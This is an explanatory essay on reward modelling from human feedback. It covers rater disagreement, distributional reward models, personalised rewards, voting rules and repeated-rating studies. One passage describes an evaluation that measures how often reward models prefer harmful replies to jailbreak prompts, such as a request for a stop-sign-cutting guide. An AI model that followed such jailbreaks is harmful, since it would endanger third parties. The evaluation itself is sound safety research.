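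### Helpful labels and harmless labels

Hidden context can also come from the instructions a company gives its raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which each item is a conversation with two replies from the assistant. For half of the items, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third model on both halves together, with no indication of which instruction each label followed.

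They then collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and paired a safe reply with a harmful one for each. In one, the user asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The jailbreak rate is how often the reward model scores the harmful reply higher. The researchers also measured how often each model agreed with raters about which reply to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

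The experiment included two versions of *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. One version learns an average and a spread, and the other learns a probability for each of several score levels. The cautious variants rank answers by the bottom 1% of the range, so an answer that some raters may strongly dislike gets a low score.

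| Labels | Method | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Score levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Score levels, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The harmless-only model resists jailbreaks but is no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The standard model trained on both halves recovers most of the helpfulness but prefers a quarter of the harmful replies. Both versions that learn a range of scores prefer slightly more of them, until the engineer adds the cautious rule. The researchers did not train chatbots with these reward models, so the figures describe only the models' scores.

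The range of scores is more clearly useful for detecting the conflict. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explain, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the average-and-spread version, this share was 0.89 for the helpful labels, 0.77 for the harmless labels and 0.53 for both together. In the version with score levels, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from the combined labels in one version and from the harmless labels alone in the other, an engineer would need a comparison dataset to interpret it.

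The cautious rule works here because everyone agrees afterwards that the harmless raters should have prevailed. In the Pell Grants example, it would again make the wrong choice. If omitting the grants is worth 0 to every student and mentioning them is worth -1 to high-income students, the cautious rule omits the grants no matter how much low-income students would gain from hearing about them.

### What the remedies assume

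The table shows what the main alternatives would do with the 60–40 raters.

| Approach | What it relies on | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores, ranked by average | An assumed shape for the range | A |
| Range of scores, cautious | The same, and that disagreement signals danger | B |
| A reward for each user or group | Several labels from each person | A for 60%, B for 40% |
| Nash learning | Majorities should decide | A |
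| Mixture of orderings | A few stable rankings behind the data | Finds both rankings but doesn't choose |

A learner that gives each answer an average and a spread can match these raters almost exactly by giving A a wide spread and B and C narrow ones. A then has the highest average and the worst bottom 1%. The wide spread correctly marks A as the divisive answer, but it doesn't show which users would want it.

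In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) fit rewards to individual users instead of using one reward for everyone. They train a network that turns a few of a user's labels into a short numerical description of that user, and a reward model that takes the description as an extra input. They tested it on simulated users who judged answers by different standards, such as helpfulness or honesty. With two kinds of user and a reward model built on GPT-2, it predicted 75% of the labels correctly, while a standard model and a distributional one each got about 50%. With four kinds of user, it reached 61%, against 53% for the other two models.

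The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so a single reward was unlikely to do better than chance. They say that no large, realistic dataset of such users existed yet. A new user must also answer two to eight questions from a fixed survey. The learned rewards varied widely in scale between users, so for some robot tasks the researchers replaced each score with the user's average chance of preferring that option to others. This is a Borda count for one person, which causes fewer problems because it doesn't combine groups.

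*Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't use scores. It trains a model to predict which of two answers raters would prefer, then has two chatbots compete to write the preferred answer. The aim is a *Nash equilibrium*, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. If one answer beats every other by majority, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium mixes several answers only if no answer beats all the others. With the three equal groups, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

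They present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it doesn't help a minority facing a single larger group. The 40% who rank A last would get A every time, while standard training would have given them their favourite. The case for Nash learning as a safeguard against large losses is stronger. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues on how large the ratio of the best policy's average reward to the chosen policy's can be. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and η measures how reliably labels follow them. When η is large, the ratio can reach at least η under standard training. Nash learning keeps it to about η/2, and no method can guarantee a lower ratio from one anonymous comparison per rater.

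The last approach is to infer the separate rankings behind the pooled data. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) assume that each label comes from one of several Bradley–Terry models, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. Most of their data are language models' choices, but they also fitted human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. In the human data, the largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored saving children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, favored saving law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives, often at the expense of the first group. The remaining 15% did not clearly match either pattern.

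This method doesn't require knowing who gave which label, so it is attractive for existing datasets. It would work for the 60–40 raters, because only one mix of strict rankings produces those three percentages. Other data fit more than one mix. If every pair splits evenly, half the raters might rank A, B, C and the other half the reverse, or half might rank B, C, A and the other half the reverse. A component also may not represent anyone's values. When Chawla and colleagues asked one language model to compare the populations of 50 US cities, two of its components ranked Denver third and the largest ranked it 41st, which reflects confusion about Denver rather than a difference of opinion. They acknowledge that no evidence outside the labels has yet confirmed the components they found.

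### Choosing a rule or keeping views apart

One response is to accept that a shared reward is the result of a vote and to choose the voting rule openly. An engineer who uses the standard loss has already chosen Borda count, probably without knowing it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) designs loss functions that each correspond to a known voting rule and works out which fairness properties each one satisfies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that this approach makes the trade-offs explicit and auditable.

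The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule has every property people might want, so the choice of a rule for pooling raters needs a defence. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 points to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's values together ranks the first answer higher, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, which its defenders like but its critics consider bland.

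Keeping views apart makes the most sense where people don't need to agree. If some users want detailed answers and others want short ones, a compromise may suit neither, and serving each group separately doesn't harm the other. But Halpern and colleagues warn that personal rewards can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. Some answers also affect people other than the user who asked. Someone who wants to cut down a stop sign may consistently prefer a chatbot that explains how, but removing the sign would endanger other drivers. Questions like that need a shared rule, and somebody has to decide which questions it covers.

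Choosing a rule doesn't guarantee that the trained model will follow it. The Borda theorem assumes that every answer can have its own score, while a real reward model calculates scores from features that many answers share. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a model which adds up weighted features can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers. This can happen with the standard loss and with many alternatives to it. An engineer who has announced a voting rule still has to check the finished model against it, starting with the pairs on which all the raters agree.

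## Raters who disagree with one another

The 60–40 raters were hypothetical, so we could assume that every label expressed a settled opinion. When real raters disagree, we can't assume this. For years, outsiders could rarely even see the disagreements, because public preference datasets either had one rater per pair or merged several raters' labels into one before release. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two of these datasets, examined why the raters had disagreed, and tested what reward models learn from the disputed pairs.

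### How often raters disagree

The first dataset, MultiPref, contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, mostly to requests from real chatbot users. Four raters compared each pair on a five-point scale, marking one answer as slightly or significantly better, or the two as tied. The second, HelpSteer2, contains about 12,000 pairs. Three to five raters gave each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, treating a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

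A pair counts as *diverging* if raters picked different winners and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge.

These shares depend on how many raters judge each pair. If there were no ties and every rater independently made a mistake 10% of the time, two raters would split on 18% of pairs, four on 34% and five on 41%. With a 12% error rate, four raters would split on 40%, so MultiPref's 39% doesn't by itself show that the raters had different tastes.

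*Cohen's kappa* measures how far agreement between two raters exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each choose the first answer half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa is 0.4. Zhang and colleagues use a weighted version that penalises each mismatch by the square of its distance on the scale, so a mismatch between opposite ends counts 16 times as much as a mismatch of one step. Kappa is 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. For MultiPref, this means the squared mismatches were 73% as large as they would be if the labels were shuffled among the pairs.

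Kappa measures how much raters agree but not why they disagree. The three populations in the previous section that each produced a 60–40 split all have a kappa of zero on that pair.

Expertise doesn't remove the disagreement either. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two people who had passed a screening as experts rated each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

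This looks like a difference in standards between experts and crowdworkers, but random errors could also produce it. Ignoring ties, four raters with identical standards would produce about the same figure if each made a mistake 18% of the time. A fairer test would be to regroup the four raters into two teams, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and check whether reversals became less common.

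Another of Jha's results is harder to explain as ordinary noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters should disagree less when one answer is much better. Yet the experts disagreed with the crowdworkers on 48% of pairs when the answers came from models of similar quality, and on 51% when the models were far apart in quality. This is weak evidence against noise, because a better model doesn't always write the better answer.

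### Ten causes of disagreement

To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages of pairs with each cause add up to about 160.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
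| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

In one example of an unclear request, a user told a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's strengths in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt. In an example of answers that differed in length, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers were 356 and 53 words long. The two datasets differ most on refusals, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection of harmful requests.

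Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Kappa for choosing exactly the same set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. A similar measure that credits partial overlap was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. Agreement was moderate, so differences of a few percentage points between causes mean little.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from rater error. But random errors would be hard to detect with their method. A researcher can't tell from the two answers that a rater clicked on the wrong one, and since almost any two answers differ in length or format, a researcher looking for a cause will usually find one. Zhang and colleagues could have tested these explanations by looking for the same differences in pairs on which the raters agreed. If those answers differ in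 length just as often, length doesn't explain the disagreement.

### A reason does not rule out an error

Even when a researcher identifies the right cause of a disagreement, a rater may still have made a mistake. One MultiPref prompt was a garbled version of three times nine minus seven, which equals 20. In one answer, the chatbot wrote that the expression could not be evaluated. Zhang and colleagues list this pair of answers under refusals over the model's abilities, but a rater who chose that answer because they thought the problem had no solution would have been wrong.

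Answer length is a more important case. Earlier research found that raters tend to favour long answers overall. Suppose some raters prefer them because they look thorough, while others read closely enough to notice the padding. The cause of their disagreement is clear, but if the intended goal is a useful answer, the first group is making a systematic error. That error would teach a learner to reward padding.

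The evidence therefore counts against treating all disagreement as random error. It doesn't rule out error, because whether a rater is mistaken depends on the intended goal. Someone choosing a necklace can't be wrong about wanting a 53-word answer for themselves, but a paid rater can be wrong about what a stranger would want.

Some labels may not reflect a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes between stable preferences, weak preferences that depend on how the question is asked, and answers that raters give without having any preference. A rater with no preference might choose the longer answer merely because the form requires a choice. Length would have influenced the rater, but it would be misleading to call the label a preference.

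### How reward models score disputed pairs

Zhang and colleagues next trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. One version was trained on the majority's choice for each pair, and the other on every rater's label. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the answer it favoured on pairs left out of training.

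| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with strong preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices was as confident about diverging pairs as about agreed ones, and most confident when raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every label lowered confidence on diverging pairs to 66%, which is reasonable when four raters may split three to one or two to two. But it also lowered confidence on agreed pairs to 67%, which is much too low.

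Across all the MultiPref test pairs, the model trained on every label had an average confidence of 65%, and its choices matched 65% of the raters' labels. The model trained on majority choices was overconfident, with an average confidence of 76% and choices that matched only 66% of the labels. Training on every label therefore corrected the overconfidence on average, but the model's confidence still didn't show which pairs were disputed.

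To separate them, Zhang and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, as Siththaranjan and colleagues had done. Their models also learn from ties and from how strongly each rater preferred an answer, and they account for raters judging similar answers similarly. The test measures how often a model ranks a randomly chosen diverging pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

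| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, majority choices | 46% | 48% |
| Standard, all labels | 44% | 49% |
| Average and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method | 55% | 57% |
| Average and spread, new method | 62% | 58% |
| Share of raters giving each score from 1 to 5 | – | 65% |

The best range-based model beats the best standard Bradley–Terry model by 16 percentage points on each dataset. Unlike the older version, the new average-and-spread model also predicts preferences as accurately as the standard models. But 62% is still close to guessing. An engineer could use such a model to choose pairs to review again, but deleting every pair it flagged would also remove many on which raters agreed.

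More data may help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) identifies four public datasets with several labels per pair. Besides MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it lists HelpSteer3, with about 20,000 pairs after processing, and PersonalLLM, with about 40,000.

Companies also use chatbots to judge other chatbots, and these judges have a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues found that one judge picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, compared with 73% of its agreed pairs. When raters disagreed over whether a chatbot should have complied or refused, the judge picked the response that complied 68% of the time and the one that refused 18% of the time. If a company wanted its chatbot to refuse any request that some raters considered unsafe, the chatbot would lose marks for doing so.

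### Safety ratings by different groups

With only four raters per pair, researchers can't tell whether a lone dissenter represents a large part of the population. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) used far more raters in *DICES Dataset*. In the smaller of their two collections, 123 people in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label.

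The remaining 104 raters can reveal views that a small panel would miss. Suppose 30% of the population would call a conversation unsafe. Three raters would all call it safe 34% of the time, but the share of 104 raters who call it unsafe would usually be within nine percentage points of 30%.

Aroyo and colleagues also compared how well raters agreed with others of the same race or ethnicity. Latine raters agreed with each other most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular response. Such measures can conflict because a group that labels almost every conversation safe will have large majorities, even if its raters give their few "unsafe" labels to different conversations.

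High agreement within each group doesn't mean that the groups disagree with one another. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare the groups' verdicts on the same conversations. This design allows that comparison, though each group has only 13 to 25 people. A difference between groups would be evidence against purely random error, but it would not show which group, if either, was mistaken.

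### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

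In interviews, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another considered whether the response would lead the person to seek help, and the third stressed cultural context. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but coherent clinical philosophies and doubt that further training or discussion would resolve the disagreement.

Agreement was lowest on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot states its limits. Rater C gave 92% of the responses a 2, while Rater A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. In the interviews, Rater C reported giving high marks only when the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

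The wording of the scoring guide could explain much of this gap. A score of 2 means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", while a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. Rater C seems to have focused on the missing disclaimer, and Rater A on the fact that the response didn't overstep. Clearer wording might bring their scores closer without changing either psychiatrist's view of good care, though someone would still have to decide whether a disclaimer is necessary.

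The harm scores have a similar problem. Jafari and colleagues describe Rater C as seeing the most potential harm, because C's harm scores were the highest. But in the published guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.7 and 4.8 would indicate the least harm. Either Rater C used the scale in reverse, or this part of the description is mistaken.

Differences in strictness also matter less for learning a goal than they seem to. If one rater scores every response a point lower than another, both still rank them in the same order. Jafari and colleagues report a negative Krippendorff's alpha, another agreement statistic, for boundaries, and take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. However, alpha also falls when raters differ in strictness. The intraclass correlation for boundaries was slightly positive, so on average the psychiatrists' scores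 rose and fell together, though only weakly.

### When several answers are acceptable

Some disagreement appears only because raters have to pick one answer as better. A chatbot asked when Malaysia became independent could answer 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Raters who accept both answers may still disagree if they have to choose between them.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, avoided this by letting people accept as many answers as they liked. For each of 107 prompts, three of the twenty Malaysian participants judged the same three answers. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. Chua and colleagues argue that keeping only the most popular answer discards valid alternatives. In this study, it mostly discards answers that a majority accepted, rather than minority views.

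The 79% figure is less informative than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same condition. The participants' written explanations are better evidence that they had reasons for accepting several answers. In one case, two of the three participants accepted an answer about showing solidarity with Gaza at work because it balanced moral principle with career obligations.

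A single reward function can also preserve the alternatives by giving 1957 and 1963 the same high score. An engineer loses that information by recording only the winning answer or making raters choose one.

### What one judgment per item can show

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians about whether chatbot answers met specific medical criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Unlike the psychiatrists when they scored boundaries, the physicians differed little in overall strictness, which explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgments. The criterion being judged explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

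Physicians disagreed 28% of the time when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguously worded, and 13% of the time when the prompt was clear, whether or not the medicine itself was uncertain. This suggests that physicians fill gaps in a prompt with different assumptions. One of the psychiatrists described doing this: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

However, different readings of the task explain only part of the disagreement. The type of uncertainty accounted for about 3% of the variation among the physicians, and Zhang and colleagues found unclear requests in about a fifth of diverging pairs. Both figures could be too low, because raters may also interpret the instructions differently, which a label on the prompt wouldn't capture.

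No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell lasting differences of opinion about a case from momentary lapses. The psychiatrists also rated each response only once. If one of the four raters of a MultiPref pair disagrees with the other three, the labels don't show whether that rater would make the same choice again.

Judgments of different items can still reveal a stable standard. Rater C gave 332 of 360 responses the same score for boundaries, which is very unlikely to result from repeated slips. MultiPref's 189 raters judged about 225 pairs each, so an engineer could check whether those who favoured short answers in their first hundred pairs kept doing so. Such checks require datasets that keep each rater's labels, and Jha notes that few do.

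This method can only find tendencies that recur across many items, such as a preference for brevity. If a rater chooses an unusual answer to one question about necklaces, their other labels may not show whether they meant it. The direct way to find out is to show them the same pair again.

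## The same rater asked twice

Suppose a rater sees the same pair of answers again a week later and picks the other one. One of the two choices may have been a slip, or the rater may have changed their mind. The rater may also never have had a preference, in which case there may be no goal to identify. This differs from the problem in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns goals that exist but can't be identified from behaviour.

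### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse described a group of Americans who had answered the same political questions three times over four years. On some questions, people's answers in one interview barely predicted their answers in the next. On one question, about government and private business, answers four years apart matched about as often as answers two years apart, whereas they would have matched less often if people had been slowly changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm opinion and everyone else answered more or less at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions could make people with real opinions look just as unstable.

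The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote about *constructed preferences*, which people form when asked, from whatever considerations stand out. In a 1971 experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. A learner trained on their choices would rank the bets in the opposite order from one trained on their prices.

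Raters with non-attitudes guess, and with enough labels their guesses cancel out and leave the learner nearly indifferent. Constructed preferences follow the wording or format of the question, so collecting more labels in the same way only makes the learner more confident in a preference that came from the question.

### One greeting, three scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for both in two public datasets. For the first, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 chatbots. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to them. For the second, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 chatbot requests for harmfulness,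 from 0 to 100.

Neither team repeated questions on purpose, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental near-repeats. They used a language model to turn each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then compared pairs of prompts that the same person had rated and whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms (identical texts score 1). The threshold was lower in PluriHarms because nobody there rated the same request twice. A pair counted as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the score shifts within raters.

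| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's own rate | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues read these cases and sorted them by what had probably gone wrong.

| Judged to be | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
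| No real attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement error | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 |

They reasoned that nobody has a view about a routine greeting, so scores that span the scale can't reflect one. The same person could find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced one day and evasive the next.

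### What counts as the same question

The sorting is partly circular. All 18 cases that involved greetings, thanks and similar pleasantries went into the first category. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories are meaningful, but they had used the type of content to decide which category each case belonged in. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and that a missing attitude and a very unstable one can look identical.

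The slider may explain some of the strangest scores. Kirk and colleagues found spikes in the scores at 1, 50 and 100, and attribute the one at 50 to people who didn't move the slider. The middle score for the greeting may therefore mean only that the rater skipped it. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50.

Some of the repeat ratings may have been made at the same time. After the opening message of each conversation, participants saw two replies from the same chatbot side by side, and short replies can easily be identical. In one of the examples, a reply to a thank-you message scored 100 and 50. If both copies were on the same screen, the rater may have scored one and ignored the other, without changing their mind.

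We also can't calculate a rate from the 44 cases, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The 19.9% is a rate, but it includes repeats that weren't exact. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, the prompts or the replies differed, usually the replies, and a rater can reasonably give different scores to different replies.

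In the first table, only a fifth of the PRISM pairs are inconsistent, yet the typical rater is inconsistent on more than half of theirs. The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs. In a robustness check, Ghafouri and colleagues used 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent, and the median rater's rate of 56.4% fits that larger set. Most of those pairs are probably not repeats. Each opening message in PRISM drew up to four replies from different chatbots, and the dataset's totals imply that pairing the replies to each opening message would give roughly 42,000 to 44,000 pairs. If the larger set consists mostly of these pairs, the 56.4% measures how often people score two different replies to one message at least 15 points apart, which raters are supposed to do.

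In PluriHarms, the 673 comparisons come from only seven pairs of requests. Li and colleagues generated the requests as variants that differ in severity, so two similar requests may deserve different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs differed in a way that should matter, for example because one request sought more personal information than the other. The other three pairs were the same request in different words. On those three, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points.

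This is the best evidence in the study that wording affects judgments, but only if the requests were equivalent. The largest gaps came from a pair about sabotaging an industrial safety system. One person gave the two versions 100 and 0, and on average raters scored one version 15 points higher. Either the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction, or the raters saw a difference that the researchers had missed.

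### Inconsistency that leans one way

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the least consistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. For this result they used a different measure of consistency, dividing the variance of each person's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of equally large random samples of that person's scores. People in the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average.

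To see how this affects verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority view, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. Removing the less consistent raters therefore changes about 11% of verdicts, and the 18.6% appears to come from adding the two counts. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, so some verdicts would change with any split, and a comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many.

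Careful raters may also score worse on this measure. Suppose five requests about privacy range from harmless to serious. One rater scores them all between 90 and 100, while another gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Both might repeat their scores exactly if someone asked again. But if both use the whole scale on other themes, the second rater will look much less consistent on this measure.

If unsteady raters are more lenient, averaging won't remove the effect. Suppose steady raters give a request 57 on average and unsteady raters give it 44. With equal numbers of each, the overall average is 50.5, which counts as harmful. If 60% of the raters are unsteady, it is 49.2, which counts as harmless. A larger panel would measure that 49.2 more precisely, but the 13-point gap between the groups would remain, and a reward model trained on the panel's scores would learn the leniency.

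Leniency is an error only if the consistent raters are right, and their consistency doesn't prove that, since someone who calls every request harmful is also perfectly consistent. The 13-point gap is also between different people, so it doesn't show whether one person's judgments drift towards leniency. To find that out, researchers would have to show the same person the same requests more than once.

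### Repeats by design

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) planned to repeat some questions. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, they asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, each session had 60 questions, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in varying positions on the screen. The analysis covered 52 people.

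Participants departed from their own usual choice 1% of the time or less on the three pairs chosen to be easy, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three hard pairs. So two answers from the same person to the same hard pair differed about a fifth of the time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistency, because people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one hard pair. They also changed their answers more often when Boerstler and colleagues had estimated nearly equal priorities for the two patients. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern, so a learner can use some of the inconsistency as a sign that the choice was close. But models fitted to different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some people also changed how they weighed the patients' circumstances.

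*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a similar test with chatbot answers. Participants compared answers to questions from their own chat histories, so they were judging for themselves. Three days later, ten of them compared 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, though with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

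Ignoring ties, the 68% agreement could arise in at least two ways. People could have a settled preference on every pair, with each answer having a 20% chance of being wrong. Or they could have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest, in which case the disagreements wouldn't be errors. Asking a third time wouldn't help us tell which is right, because both explanations predict three identical answers 52% of the time. Asking ten times would, because the first explanation predicts ten identical answers on 11% of the pairs and the second predicts them on 36%.

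Few companies will ask every question ten times. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items once, which would raise the cost by a similar percentage. This is enough to identify raters who answer at random, but the researchers note that it can't distinguish missing preferences from constructed ones.

### How economists treat conflicting choices

Economists can test whether someone's choices could come from any goal at all. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved exactly when a list of purchases at known prices fits some utility function, the economist's term for a goal. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the first must be at least as good to the shopper. If the other was cheaper, the first must be better, since the shopper could have bought the cheaper one and spent the leftover money on more goods. The purchases fit some utility function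 if and only if these comparisons never form a circle that includes a "better". The theorem assumes that shoppers always want more of something. Without that assumption, a goal that ranks all baskets equally would fit any list.

Suppose apples cost $1 and loaves of bread $2 on Monday, and a shopper spends $10 on two apples and four loaves. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on four apples and two loaves. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $8. Each purchase therefore implies that the shopper prefers that day's basket to the other, so no utility function fits both.

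Afriat also proposed an efficiency index that measures how serious such a conflict is. A relaxed version of the test counts a purchase as evidence against another basket only if that basket would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest *e* at which the purchases pass. Here it is 0.8, as if the shopper were willing to waste a fifth of the budget.

Lowering *e* works like raising the error tolerance. Just below 0.8, the conflict disappears, but so does all the evidence about which basket is better. At zero, every utility function passes if it rates every purchase at least as high as buying nothing.

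A shopper who faces the same choice repeatedly and alternates between two equally expensive baskets still passes the test, because the shopper may be indifferent between them. Indifference can't explain the three different scores for the greeting, because a goal that depends only on the answer would give the same answer the same score each time.

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to rank options without assuming that people have a utility function. They rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the choice is presented. If the rater who picks A over B, B over C and C over A also picks A when all three are available, A still ranks above B, and B above C. But A and C are unranked relative to each other, because the rater has chosen each when the other was available. The resulting ranking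 has no cycle, and A is the only answer with nothing ranked above it.

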